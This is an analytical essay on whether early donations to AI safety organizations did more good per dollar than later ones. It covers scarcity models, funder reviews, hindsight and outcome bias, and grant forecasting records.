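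Lightcone chose figures that favored it, although they came from its former funder. The figures are also average costs. Another dollar given to a website may add little, because its users write most of the content for free.

A second survey in 2023 reached about 350 people. A question about their four main influences drew about 125 mentions of 80,000 Hours, 45 of Yudkowsky's writing and 40 of the rest of LessWrong. Lightcone Infrastructure divided these counts by budgets and got 6.4 mentions per million dollars for 80,000 Hours and 6.8 for itself, while admitting that this was "definitely an abuse of numbers". It left out Yudkowsky's writing because it did not know how to estimate the cost.

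Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences over about three years, and the Singularity Institute planned to spend $541,080 in 2009. If it spent that much in each of the three years, the total was about $1.6 million. That works out to roughly 28 mentions per million dollars, more than four times the figure for 80,000 Hours.

In some ways, the comparison overstates what the Institute's donors achieved. The 45 answers cover everything Yudkowsky has written, including the Harry Potter novel and later work, and he would have written something without their money. His writing had also had more than a decade to reach readers. On the other hand, the calculation counts the Institute's whole budget as spending on him, though it also paid for other staff and projects, and it leaves out people he influenced who had left the field or joined it too early for the survey. The early gifts look cheap for the influence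 they bought, but the calculation doesn't show whether that influence was good.

### A funder's review from 2025

Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, gives experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 and lets them choose projects to fund. In 2025 it published Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, which looks back at some of these choices. Richardson had recently joined Manifund, called the judgments "low-confidence hot takes", and used the review to invite new donations. The review covers only selected examples, so it gives no success rate to compare with Sempere's.

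One of Richardson's favorite grants was the $143,200 that four experts gave in late 2023 to a research team that became Timaeus. The team wanted to test whether studying how neural networks change during training could help with alignment. It has since published several papers and received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its leader, Jesse Hoogland, said Manifund's money let the research start months earlier and probably helped attract other funders. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got the later money anyway. If so, Manifund's grant paid for some months of research and made the team more financially secure, but the organization's existence didn't depend on it.

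The grant to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, is harder to judge. ChinaTalk had been running on about $35,000 a year when Manifund's experts gave it $37,000. Its audience then grew from 26,000 subscribers to 51,000, and Richardson praised it for covering the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media noticed the company. But ChinaTalk was already growing and later found other funding, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from Manifund's money.

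Richardson was more critical of a small grant for a yearly guide to AI safety research. Two experts gave $9,000, and other donors then added more. The guide appeared in December 2024 but attracted less attention than the previous edition, and its authors never made the polished version planned for policymakers. Richardson would still have made the grant knowing all this. Neel Nanda, one of the two experts, was less convinced that it had been a particularly good grant.

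## Were the early opportunities unusually good?

A few gifts from before 2020 had effects that no donor could expect to buy for the same money today, while others achieved very little. The table compares the main ones. All its entries except the gift sizes are judgments, and whether a gift counts as helpful or harmful depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI companies are.

| Gift | Size | Chance that others would have paid | Main channel of effect | Likely sign | Strength of evidence |
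|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinses to the Singularity Institute, 2000–02 | Unknown | Very low | Got the Institute started | Unclear | Weak |
| Thiel to the Singularity Institute, 2005–15 | $1.6 million | Low in the early years | Yudkowsky's writing, LessWrong, the introduction of DeepMind's founders | Disputed | Good on what happened, weak on the alternative |
| Martin to FHI, 2005–14 | £2.5 million | Low | Bostrom's time to write *Superintelligence* | Probably good | Fairly strong |
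| Amlin to FHI, 2013–16 | £900,000 | Unclear | Research on insurers' models | Good, but tiny for AI safety | Fairly strong |
| Musk to FLI, 2015 | $10 million | Low for the program, higher for many of its projects | Drew some academics into the field | Probably good | Moderate |
| Musk to OpenAI, from 2016 | $38 million | Low in 2016, higher by 2017 | Helped launch a leading AI company | Disputed | Strong on the money, weak on safety |
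| Open Philanthropy to CHAI, 2016 | $5.6 million | Low for several years | Students, some of them now professors | Probably good | Moderate |
| Open Philanthropy to MIRI, 2016–17 | $4.25 million | Moderate | Research, much of it secret | Near neutral | Weak |
| Open Philanthropy to FHI, 2017 | £1.6 million | Moderate | Helped start the governance center | Probably good | Moderate |
| Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million | High, within about a year | A board seat | Disputed | Weak |

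Donors were hardest to replace in the oldest cases, which also have the thinnest records. The three gifts that helped AI companies, whether on purpose or by accident, are the only ones where people dispute whether the overall effect was good or bad. That dispute has little to do with when the gifts were made.

### People, reputations and later money

In 2018 Alex Flint looked back at the Singularity Institute, FHI and GiveWell to work out what individual donors should fund next. He argued that gifts to a tiny field matter mostly through their effect on the larger field it may become. No grant would make much difference to AI if AI safety stayed tiny, and if the field grew, most of its work would be done later by people the early groups had recruited or influenced.

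Flint knew two people who traced their full-time work on AI safety to the Institute's summer fellowships, and guessed there were at least two more. He thought FHI's most important product in its first years was Bostrom's reputation. Bostrom had built it over 14 years and more than a hundred papers before *Superintelligence* reached a wide audience. A donor who judged FHI only by its research plans would have missed this.

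He also gave FHI some credit for effective altruism. Toby Ord was working there in 2009 when he helped start Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, and the wider movement grew partly out of that group. Early donations also led to larger ones. GiveWell's first supporters helped create the organization that became Open Philanthropy, which then gave away far more than they had given.

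Flint thought the Institute's early research had mattered much less. He saw little in the technical literature of 2018 that built on any of it except the work on decision theory. Campos and Schiff rate the early ideas more highly, noting that researchers still use concepts that MIRI and FHI promoted, such as "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Both views can be right, since researchers can keep using a field's early terms without using its early methods.

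Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey later supported Flint's view that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing was influential. But Flint called his history very rough and deliberately avoided saying whether the effects were good or bad. He also thought early donors would have struggled to foresee the effects on culture, so his argument supports crediting them more for results than for judgment.

### Scarcity

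Early money may also have gone further because there was so little of it. Suppose the good that a field does each year grows with the logarithm of its total spending, so that every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to total spending, and a dollar added to a $1 million field does 100 times as much good as a dollar added to a $100 million field.

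AI safety funding was much smaller in the mid-2010s than it is now. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put total spending at $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at FHI and MIRI, and at $6.56 million in 2016. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summary from mid-2026, lists gifts that add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

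The last column of the next table uses a gentler rule, under which value grows with the square root of spending.

| Year | Total for the field | A dollar's value relative to 2026 (logarithm) | A dollar's value relative to 2026 (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | 1,000 | 32 |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | 270 | 17 |
| 2025 | About $550 million | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 2026 (expected) | About $1.8 billion | 1 | 1 |

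The totals are not strictly comparable. The older ones estimate what organizations spent, while the newer ones add up grants, some of which may cover several years or be counted twice. Definitions also differ. For 2024, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counted $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, but Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $168 million for technical safety, security and building the field. An error of that size would not matter much if the ratio is a thousand.

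The choice of rule matters far more, and nobody has the data to make it. The logarithm rule also fails near zero, where it makes the first dollar infinitely valuable, yet the Singularity Institute spent some of its first dollars on Flare, a programming language it later abandoned.

A donor in 2014 could also have invested the money and given it away in 2026. Under the logarithm rule, waiting would have been better only if the money had grown more than a thousandfold. Under the square-root rule, 32-fold growth would have been enough, and a few investors did better than that. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, a 2025 appeal to people with shares in AI companies, calculated that borrowing to double a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia in January 2021 would have multiplied an investor's money about 40 times, but hardly any donor would have taken that risk with a charitable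 budget.

### What money could not yet buy

A field can also receive little money because little in it is worth funding. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalled that a shortage of talented people and "strategic clarity" held back the funder's AI work when it began in 2015. The Singularity Institute gave a similar impression in 2011, when its staff told GiveWell they had no immediate plans for more money.

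The early field also put much of its effort into the wrong technology. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, MIRI's 2014 research agenda put little emphasis on deep learning. MIRI was still the largest technical safety group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows. Donors who gave to technical research in those years therefore mostly paid for work that MIRI's leaders later judged too slow. A donor who expected deep learning to become the dominant approach would have struggled to find a safety group working on it.

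A small field is easy to influence, for better or worse. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that only a minority of people at MIRI and FHI had a background in technical AI research, which risked giving the field ideas that would not apply to real systems. They also cite critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture". Donors who helped MIRI and FHI shape the field share responsibility for any resulting problems, as well as credit for starting the field.

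Uncertainty about whether a gift will do good or harm can remove much of the advantage of giving early. Suppose an early gift changes the world by 100 units, with a 60% chance that the change is good and a 40% chance that it is equally bad. Its expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 units. A later gift changes the world by only 1 unit, but has a 90% chance of doing good and a 10% chance of doing equal harm, so its expected value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 units. The early gift therefore has 100 times the effect but only 25 times the expected value. If its chance of doing good fell to 50%, its expected value would be zero.

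### The best gift and the average gift

A donor in 2005 could only fund the field's future work in general, including its failures. James Martin, for example, could not have set out to fund *Superintelligence*. The fair comparison is therefore between the average value of a dollar donated early and that of a dollar donated later.

A rough calculation shows how far apart the best and the average early opportunities were. If the Singularity Institute spent the amount of its 2009 budget each year from 2007 to 2009, it spent about $6.2 million from 2007 to 2014. Private funders gave FHI about £4.4 million in its first decade, or $7 million at $1.60 to the pound. The two amounts total roughly $13 million.

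Even if only Yudkowsky's main series of posts and *Superintelligence* were worth anything, the average dollar in all those years would still have done about a quarter as much good as a dollar spent on those two. This estimate counts the Institute's whole budget for three years, $1.6 million, as the cost of the posts. It counts the full $1.9 million of the program that paid Bostrom while he finished *Superintelligence* as the cost of the book. Together they cost $3.5 million, or 27% of the total.

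The gap is smaller than one might expect because there were so few places to give. Someone who split a donation between the two organizations would necessarily have helped fund both successes. By contrast, one researcher's ratings in Sempere's 2022 experiment implied that a dollar in the top grant was worth about seven times the average.

The calculation favors the early donors because it leaves out any groups that closed without leaving a record, which a donor in 2005 might have chosen instead. It also assumes that none of the gifts did harm. Someone who holds the Institute's donors responsible for DeepMind and its dangers could conclude that the average early gift did more harm than good, even though the best one was excellent.

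### Later grants that funders call successes

Recent successes don't look small beside the early ones, which is evidence against the claim that a dollar in 2014 did a thousand times as much as a dollar now. Berger's favorite example is MATS, a program that trains researchers in AI safety. Open Philanthropy first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some students connected with Stanford. Its first group had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety or security.

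These figures come from MATS and its funder, and Berger discloses that his wife works there. MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, so many of its alumni would probably have entered the field without it. Even so, it is hard to name a $250,000 gift to the Singularity Institute that clearly brought in more researchers.

MATS also helped later donors choose. Evan Hubinger, one of the experts who funded Timaeus through Manifund, had mentored its leader at MATS. Richardson points out that Hubinger knew things about the team that other donors could not. Early donors had no such training program to learn from.

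But later donors are easier to replace. Richardson conceded that this was true of Timaeus, whereas Yudkowsky had to appeal publicly for funding when the Atkinses stopped giving. Some areas of this well-funded field are still short of money. Joel Becker, who helped fund ChinaTalk, said philanthropists were afraid to fund anything related to China, partly because they lacked expertise and partly for political reasons.

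Funders can also create opportunities that nobody else was about to pay for. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its best grants became possible only after its staff recruited a founder or more or less built the organization themselves. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, quotes Berger as saying that Redwood Research's work "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". But this claim is about philanthropy as a whole, so it doesn't show what would have happened if one donor had not given.

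Good projects still appear, but a donor is less often the only person willing to fund them. The early opportunities were probably better on average, assuming the early field did more good than harm. The difference looks closer to the factor of a few dozen given by the square-root rule than to a factor of a thousand, and it may be even smaller.

### Donors facing the same choice now

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 has made the record of early donations practically important. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion and that its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, so anyone who gives before then is, to a small degree, an early donor.

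Kaufman (2025) anticipated this in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* He wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it, and did not want to repeat the mistake. He imagined a charity that would get $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. With $200,000 to give, he would rather give it all now than split it evenly between the two years, because the second $100,000 would raise this year's funding by 9% but next year's by only 1%. Under the logarithm rule, giving everything now adds ln(1.2) ≈ 0.18, while splitting adds ln(1.1) + ln(1.01) ≈ 0.11, so giving now does about 1.7 times as much good.

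By May 2026, Kaufman thought the stronger reason to spend money now was that AI capable of transforming the world was coming very quickly. His post, reproduced by the EA Forum Podcast (2026), also repeats his earlier argument that spending now would prepare organizations to use later money well.

*Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* recommends that people whose wealth depends on AI companies sell most of the shares they plan to give away and donate the money at once. It argues that if the shares soar, other donors will have more to give too, so each dollar will matter less. Gifts made now would also make later ones more effective by giving organizations time to grow. The paper predicted far more money within one or two years. Giving has since roughly tripled, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*'s figures, but most of the increase so far has come from funders who were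 already in the field.

Some commenters replied that donors would be wiser in a year. One illustrated this with made-up numbers. A dollar for a donor's favorite project today might be worth as much as $1.70 for the same project next year. But the donor might have a new favorite by then, so $1.70 tied to the old one might be worth only $1.40 of unrestricted money. On these numbers, that donor should wait if investments will return more than 40%, while a donor sure of the project should wait only if they will return more than 70%. Others answered that people learn what works mainly by funding things.

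Richard Ngo's experience suggests the commenters have a point. In *My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025), Ngo listed gifts of about $460,000, including $360,000 of his own money, after selling some of his OpenAI shares. Before the year ended, he already wished he had halved one grant of $100,000 and refused another of $25,000. Although he knew the field well, he regretted about a sixth of the money within months.

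Ngo also said the best thinkers on AI risk are still disproportionately the people who were around very early. If he is right, early donors had an exceptional group to choose from. But he is partly judging people by whether he finds their ideas convincing, and those who started earliest have had the most time to improve.

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the opposite advice. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Tom Davidson argue that a donor who takes advanced AI seriously could expect investments to grow 10- to 100-fold. They make the case for investing most philanthropic money until an "intelligence explosion", when AI would be improving extremely fast, and spending it then. *Contra MacAskill on saving money*, a reply from August 2026, says he has suggested that a large donor might give only 5% of their budget before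 the end of 2029, and recommends 30–50% instead.

Its main argument is that other donors own the same shares. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of this year's giving. If she waits until her money has grown to $10 billion, other donors' AI shares will also have grown tenfold, and she might supply only 1% of $1 trillion.

Whether to give now or wait therefore depends heavily on how fast other people's giving grows. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a 2026 model, estimates that about $6.84 billion a year could eventually go to AI safety in the strict sense, 3.8 times the total for 2026. Under the logarithm rule, a donor should then wait if she expects her money to grow more than 3.8-fold. But all of the estimated funding comes from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. If AI shares rose tenfold, it could reach $68 billion a year, 38 times the present total, and she would have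 done better to give now.

In either case, donors today have much less to gain from hurrying than donors had in 2014. The rule that makes a 2014 dollar worth a thousand 2026 dollars makes a dollar now worth only about four later dollars under the model's forecast. MacAskill also makes an important exception to his advice for money spent now to help donors give more and better later, which he thinks will often be the best choice of all. This is close to what Flint valued in the early gifts.

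### Who benefits from the answer

Many people who praise early giving stand to gain from it. Coefficient Giving says that resources received today are worth more than those received in two years, and it also raises money from other donors. Berger told Smith that its early bets on AI "have aged really well". In the section of his letter on early bets, he celebrates MATS but leaves out the $30 million for OpenAI, a far larger gift from the same period. Berger also expects AI fortunes to produce roughly $40 billion a year in new philanthropy. The news site TNW noted that he was repeating another person's forecast and that he heads the forecast's "largest expected beneficiary".

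Charities want donors to give soon, whatever the early record shows, and Kaufman runs a nonprofit program himself. Coefficient Giving also needs staff, and in a May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it warned that for every grantmaker it fails to hire, millions of dollars will usually sit unused for another year. A commenter named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million right away. Coefficient Giving answered that some groups in that position fall below its standard and others are waiting for someone to review them. If so, donors willing to do their own research may still find good projects that the largest funder has not yet reviewed.

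People with shares in AI companies have a reason to prefer the opposite answer, because waiting lets them stay rich for longer and keep their options open. The charities that depend on them have a subtler problem, which TNW described as independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies "becoming a derivative" of what those companies are worth. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient Giving's main funders, were early investors in Anthropic. According to Pollard, they moved their stake into a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting from it personally. But if the nonprofit still holds the shares, the amount it can give away still depends on Anthropic's value.

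## How far hindsight can be trusted

Manifund cited its earlier grants as one reason for donors to fund its 2026 grants. Its *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argued that because giving is hits-based, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of ...". But almost any program that makes enough risky grants will have a few successes, whether or not it chose well.

### Judging by the winners

Suppose a donor makes 20 grants, each of which has a 5% chance of producing a result worth 100 units and otherwise produces nothing, so its expected value is 5 units. If the grants are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If one does, people will talk about that grant, and its result will make it look like a bet 20 times as good as it was.

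A fair count must include every grant, including those from donors who had no success at all. If one of a donor's 20 grants succeeds, the average is 100 / 20 = 5 units per grant, which is right. But donors with at least one success average 100 / 0.64 ≈ 156 units, or 7.8 per grant, so even a complete list of their grants makes their choices look more than 50% better than they were. People study Martin and Thiel because FHI and the Singularity Institute became well known, and overlook donors whose projects left no trace.

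Luck also makes it hard to tell good donors from bad ones. A second donor whose 20 grants each had a 10% chance of success would be twice as good at choosing, but about 39% of the time she would still have no more successes than the first donor.

Sempere's review of the Long-Term Future Fund came close to a full count. The 2020 survey could not do the same because Rose heard mainly from people who had stayed in the field.

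Manifund makes a better argument than its list of successes in *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), which calculates a 53-fold return on Manifund's first grant to Timaeus. The grant was $143,000 of the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. In June 2026 Timaeus merged into a new organization, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million, and its own grant with a proportional share, $7.6 million. That is more than the $5.2 million budget of its whole grants program to date.

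Comparing one success with the whole budget is a fair way to allow for failures. But the 20% is a guess, and below about 14% the grant would no longer cover the budget. Manifund also measured the value of its grant by how much another funder later spent, which is a more basic problem. The $160 million is a cost, and it is too early to know what Resolution will achieve with it.

### Knowing how things turned out

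People who know how something ended tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*, and the classic experiments appear in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each event had four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing about the outcome. Four other groups each read that a different outcome had happened, so three of them read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the description.

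Students who did not know the result gave the British a 34% chance of winning. Those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and knowing the outcome made it seem more likely in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. He then asked another 80 students to answer as if they did not know the result, but the average difference was still 9.2 points.

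People's memories of their own predictions are also unreliable. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later tried to recall their predictions. If they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had. A donor who remembers being confident in 2005 may be making the same mistake.

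Attempts to repeat the main experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, Chen and colleagues' *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), tested 890 people and found a moderately large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One failure, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12. The other failure may come from the same project, since both looked at symptoms of depression and describe their main results in almost the same words. Hindsight bias is probably real, but it may be weaker than commonly thought.

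Hindsight bias distorts judgments much less than the selection of winners does, even at the strength found in Fischhoff's original experiments. There, learning that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds people gave it. That would make a grant with a 5% chance of success look like one with a 9.5% chance.

*Outcome bias* is a separate error, which remains even when everyone knows the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the cases that differed only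 in outcome, success added 0.70 points to the average rating. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey questioned afterwards said outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too.

This result has held up much better. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought the outcome should count. Among the 44 who thought it should not, the average rating was still 0.75 points higher after a success.

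Baron and Hershey found a similar effect for refused gambles. Students rated a refusal as worse if the gamble would have paid off. In the same way, readers are likely to underrate the reasoning behind Karnofsky's 2012 advice to withhold money from the Singularity Institute if they think the Institute succeeded, and to overrate it if they think the Institute failed.

Outcomes still provide some evidence about a donor's judgment. Baron and Hershey accept that a good result can reveal something about what the decision-maker knew. Suppose half of all donors choose grants with a 10% chance of success and the other half choose grants with a 5% chance. One success raises the chance that a donor is in the first group from 50% to 67%, while one failure lowers it only to 49%. A donor therefore deserves a little credit for judgment after a single success but hardly any blame after a single failure.

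Aiyer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which outcome bias shrank when people first considered what the decision-maker had intended. A reviewer could do this by reading the original case for a grant before looking at its results. That is possible for Open Philanthropy's grants to CHAI and OpenAI, but much harder for Thiel's early gifts, because no public record explains his reasons at the time.

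### Predictions written in advance

A forecast written before a grant gives later judges a record that hindsight cannot change. Open Philanthropy's staff often made such forecasts, and *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) checked their accuracy. By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions across all the causes they funded and had scored 743 of them as true or false.

Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%.

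Its staff were fairly well *calibrated*: events happened about as often as their forecasts implied. But they were poor at telling likely events from unlikely ones, scoring 0.037 on a measure of this ability that runs from 0 to 0.25. About half of the events happened, so someone who said 50% every time would also have been well calibrated, but those forecasts wouldn't have helped a donor choose between grants. Prieto noted that staff spent only seconds or minutes on most forecasts.

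GiveWell, which mainly funds global health, has a similar record. According to GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), its researchers were slightly too confident when they gave very high or very low probabilities.

| | Open Philanthropy | GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions made | 2,850 by March 2022 | 660 from 2021 to 2023 |
| Predictions with a known result | 743 | 198 |
| Unlikely events | Forecasts of 10% or less averaged 6%, and 12% came true | Forecasts of 10–20% averaged 17%, and 25% came true |
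| Likely events | Forecasts above 90% came true slightly more than half the time, but there were only eight | Slightly too optimistic, especially about how soon things would happen |

In hits-based giving, unlikely events matter most. If a funder thinks a great success has a 6% chance when the true chance is 12%, the grant is twice as good as the funder believes. But some of the unlikely events in these records were probably setbacks, and underestimating their chances would make grants look better than they are.

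The records have other weaknesses. At Open Philanthropy, the person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring. Many forecasts were about things like whether a grantee would hire staff or whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. A funder could get all of these right and still be wrong about whether its grants did any good.

The forecasts were also mostly too short-range. Only 13% covered four years or more, while *Superintelligence* came out nine years after Martin's gift. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn from old forecasts with horizons of at least ten years, but found that they were often too vague to score.

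Writing a prediction down may not prevent hindsight bias. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, describes a 2026 study of 351 researchers who presented posters at conferences. Those who had registered their plans in advance found their results about as unsurprising as those who had not. A written forecast can still be useful, because other people can compare it with what happened.

### What would have happened anyway

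No forecast can show what would have happened without a gift, and the uncertainty grows as the effects become more distant. Suppose a gift led to a result through four steps, and each step had a 70% chance of depending on the one before. The chance that the result depended on the gift is then 0.7⁴, or 24%. If the chance for each step could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, the overall chance could be between 6% and 66%. One account of Thiel's donations has four such steps: the donations led to the Singularity Summit, then to DeepMind's funding, then to his conversations with Altman, and then to the founding of OpenAI.

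Funders can badly misjudge a grant's effect even when they have much better data than AI safety funders do. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) re-examined a grant for vitamin A supplements in Nigeria. On GiveWell's original assumptions, the money spent in the first two years would have prevented 2,200 deaths. GiveWell now thinks the figure is around 450, partly because more children would have received vitamin A anyway. For a $17 million grant to encourage childhood vaccination, its estimate rose from 4,300 deaths prevented to 7,900, because enrolling each child cost about half as much as expected. Both new figures are still estimates, since GiveWell cannot observe the deaths it prevented.

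GiveWell could correct its vitamin A estimate because new data showed how many children got supplements without a campaign. Nobody can collect similar data on how FHI would have fared without Martin's money, because there was only one FHI and he funded it.

Grant competitions offer a better chance to learn what donations changed. FLI turned down about 260 of its 300 applicants in 2015. The last few projects to win money and the first few to miss out were probably about equally promising, so comparing what the two groups did next would give a rough idea of the grants' effect. With only a handful of projects in each group, one unusual career could decide the result, but the comparison would still be better evidence than the winners' records alone.

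### When the sign is unsettled

Suppose a gift paid for safety research that lowered the chance of human extinction by 1 percentage point, but also sped up AI development, which raised it by 0.8 points. With a world population of 8 billion, the net reduction of 0.2 points would save 16 million lives in expectation. If the faster development instead raised the risk by 1.2 points, the same gift would cause 16 million deaths in expectation. Whether the gift was excellent or terrible therefore depends on a difference of 0.4 points in one probability, and nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely.

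Waiting to see whether humanity survives advanced AI would help only a little in judging a gift. If the risk of extinction was 10% without the gift, humanity's chance of surviving was 90.2% if the gift lowered that risk by 0.2 percentage points, and 89.8% if it raised the risk by the same amount. Survival would therefore be almost equally good evidence for both. People may learn more from the details, such as whether research funded by the gift prevented a particular accident, but many of those details do not exist yet.

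The possibility that a grant did harm also makes estimates harder to combine. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere combined researchers' comparisons with the geometric mean, which does not work for negative numbers. He had not allowed for a researcher thinking a grant had done harm, so some of his combined estimates were badly wrong.

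A reviewer can still estimate separately how much safety work a gift paid for and how much it sped up AI companies. Readers can then weigh the two according to their own view of the danger. This shows the source of a disagreement about a gift, though it doesn't settle whether the gift did more good than harm.

### Interested witnesses

People with something to gain or lose have written most accounts of the early gifts, as Moskovitz and Karnofsky did with the OpenAI grant, and some of the records that could be used to check them are confidential. People with a stake can also mislead without meaning to. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes a program that puts chlorine dispensers beside water sources in poor countries. Evidence Action, the charity that runs it, measured how many people used the chlorine, and GiveWell had examined its method and thought it understood the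 results. Then another study in Kenya found much lower use. GiveWell paid an outside group to repeat the charity's measurements, and now thinks only about a third as many people used the chlorine as it first estimated.

Julie Faller, a program director at GiveWell, thought most of the gap between the two sets of measurements arose because the charity's staff had departed from the written method in several small ways, such as in how they chose households to visit. Small errors in the same direction multiply, so four errors that each inflate a figure by 30% make it almost three times too high (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9).

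Outside reviewers of AI safety grants could check budgets and dates and ask other funders what they would have paid, though they have no test as simple as testing water for chlorine. For the early gifts, Musk's lawsuit has come closest to such a review, because it made private emails and payment records public. It revealed much less about what the payments achieved.

Careful reviewers also make mistakes. In July 2025 GiveWell reported that its $120 million for the vaccination program had prevented or would prevent about 27,000 deaths. Twelve days later it discovered an error and raised the figure to about 45,000. Outsiders know about the error only because GiveWell published the correction. Its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, said that funders very rarely compare expected and actual results systematically.

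### Paying for results afterwards

Some people want funders to reward good results instead of trying to predict them. In an *impact market*, investors pay for a charitable project in return for a share of any prize it later wins. A large funder awards the prizes after seeing which projects worked. Investors who choose well earn money to fund more projects, and the large funder does not have to pay for failures.

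Manifund began partly to create such a market. In *What happened to impact markets?*, it concludes that its small trials were not worth the complication, although it still thinks the idea is the best way to coordinate large-scale philanthropy. When Manifund proposed a session on impact markets at a recent conference, nobody signed up, even though the speakers included Christiano, who had helped develop the idea. A commenter on Manifund's piece objected that most of the prize-winning work would have happened anyway, and that people will not do much for a prize they may never get.

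A commenter on Manifund's post about Timaeus suggested a simpler scheme, in which a large funder that supports a project also pays back whoever funded it first. Small funders now have a reason to avoid projects they expect Coefficient Giving to support, and repayment would give them a reason to fund those projects early. This would probably get money to good projects sooner, but it would reward donors for guessing what Coefficient Giving likes, and they would be repaid even for projects it was wrong to support.

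Prizes also give investors too little reason to avoid harmful projects. Suppose a project is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, so its expected value to the world is zero. An investor who receives a prize worth 100 if it goes well, and loses only the original stake if it goes badly, expects to collect 50 and would therefore pay up to 50 to fund it. Making investors pay for harm would remove this incentive, but the funder would first have to know which projects had done harm.
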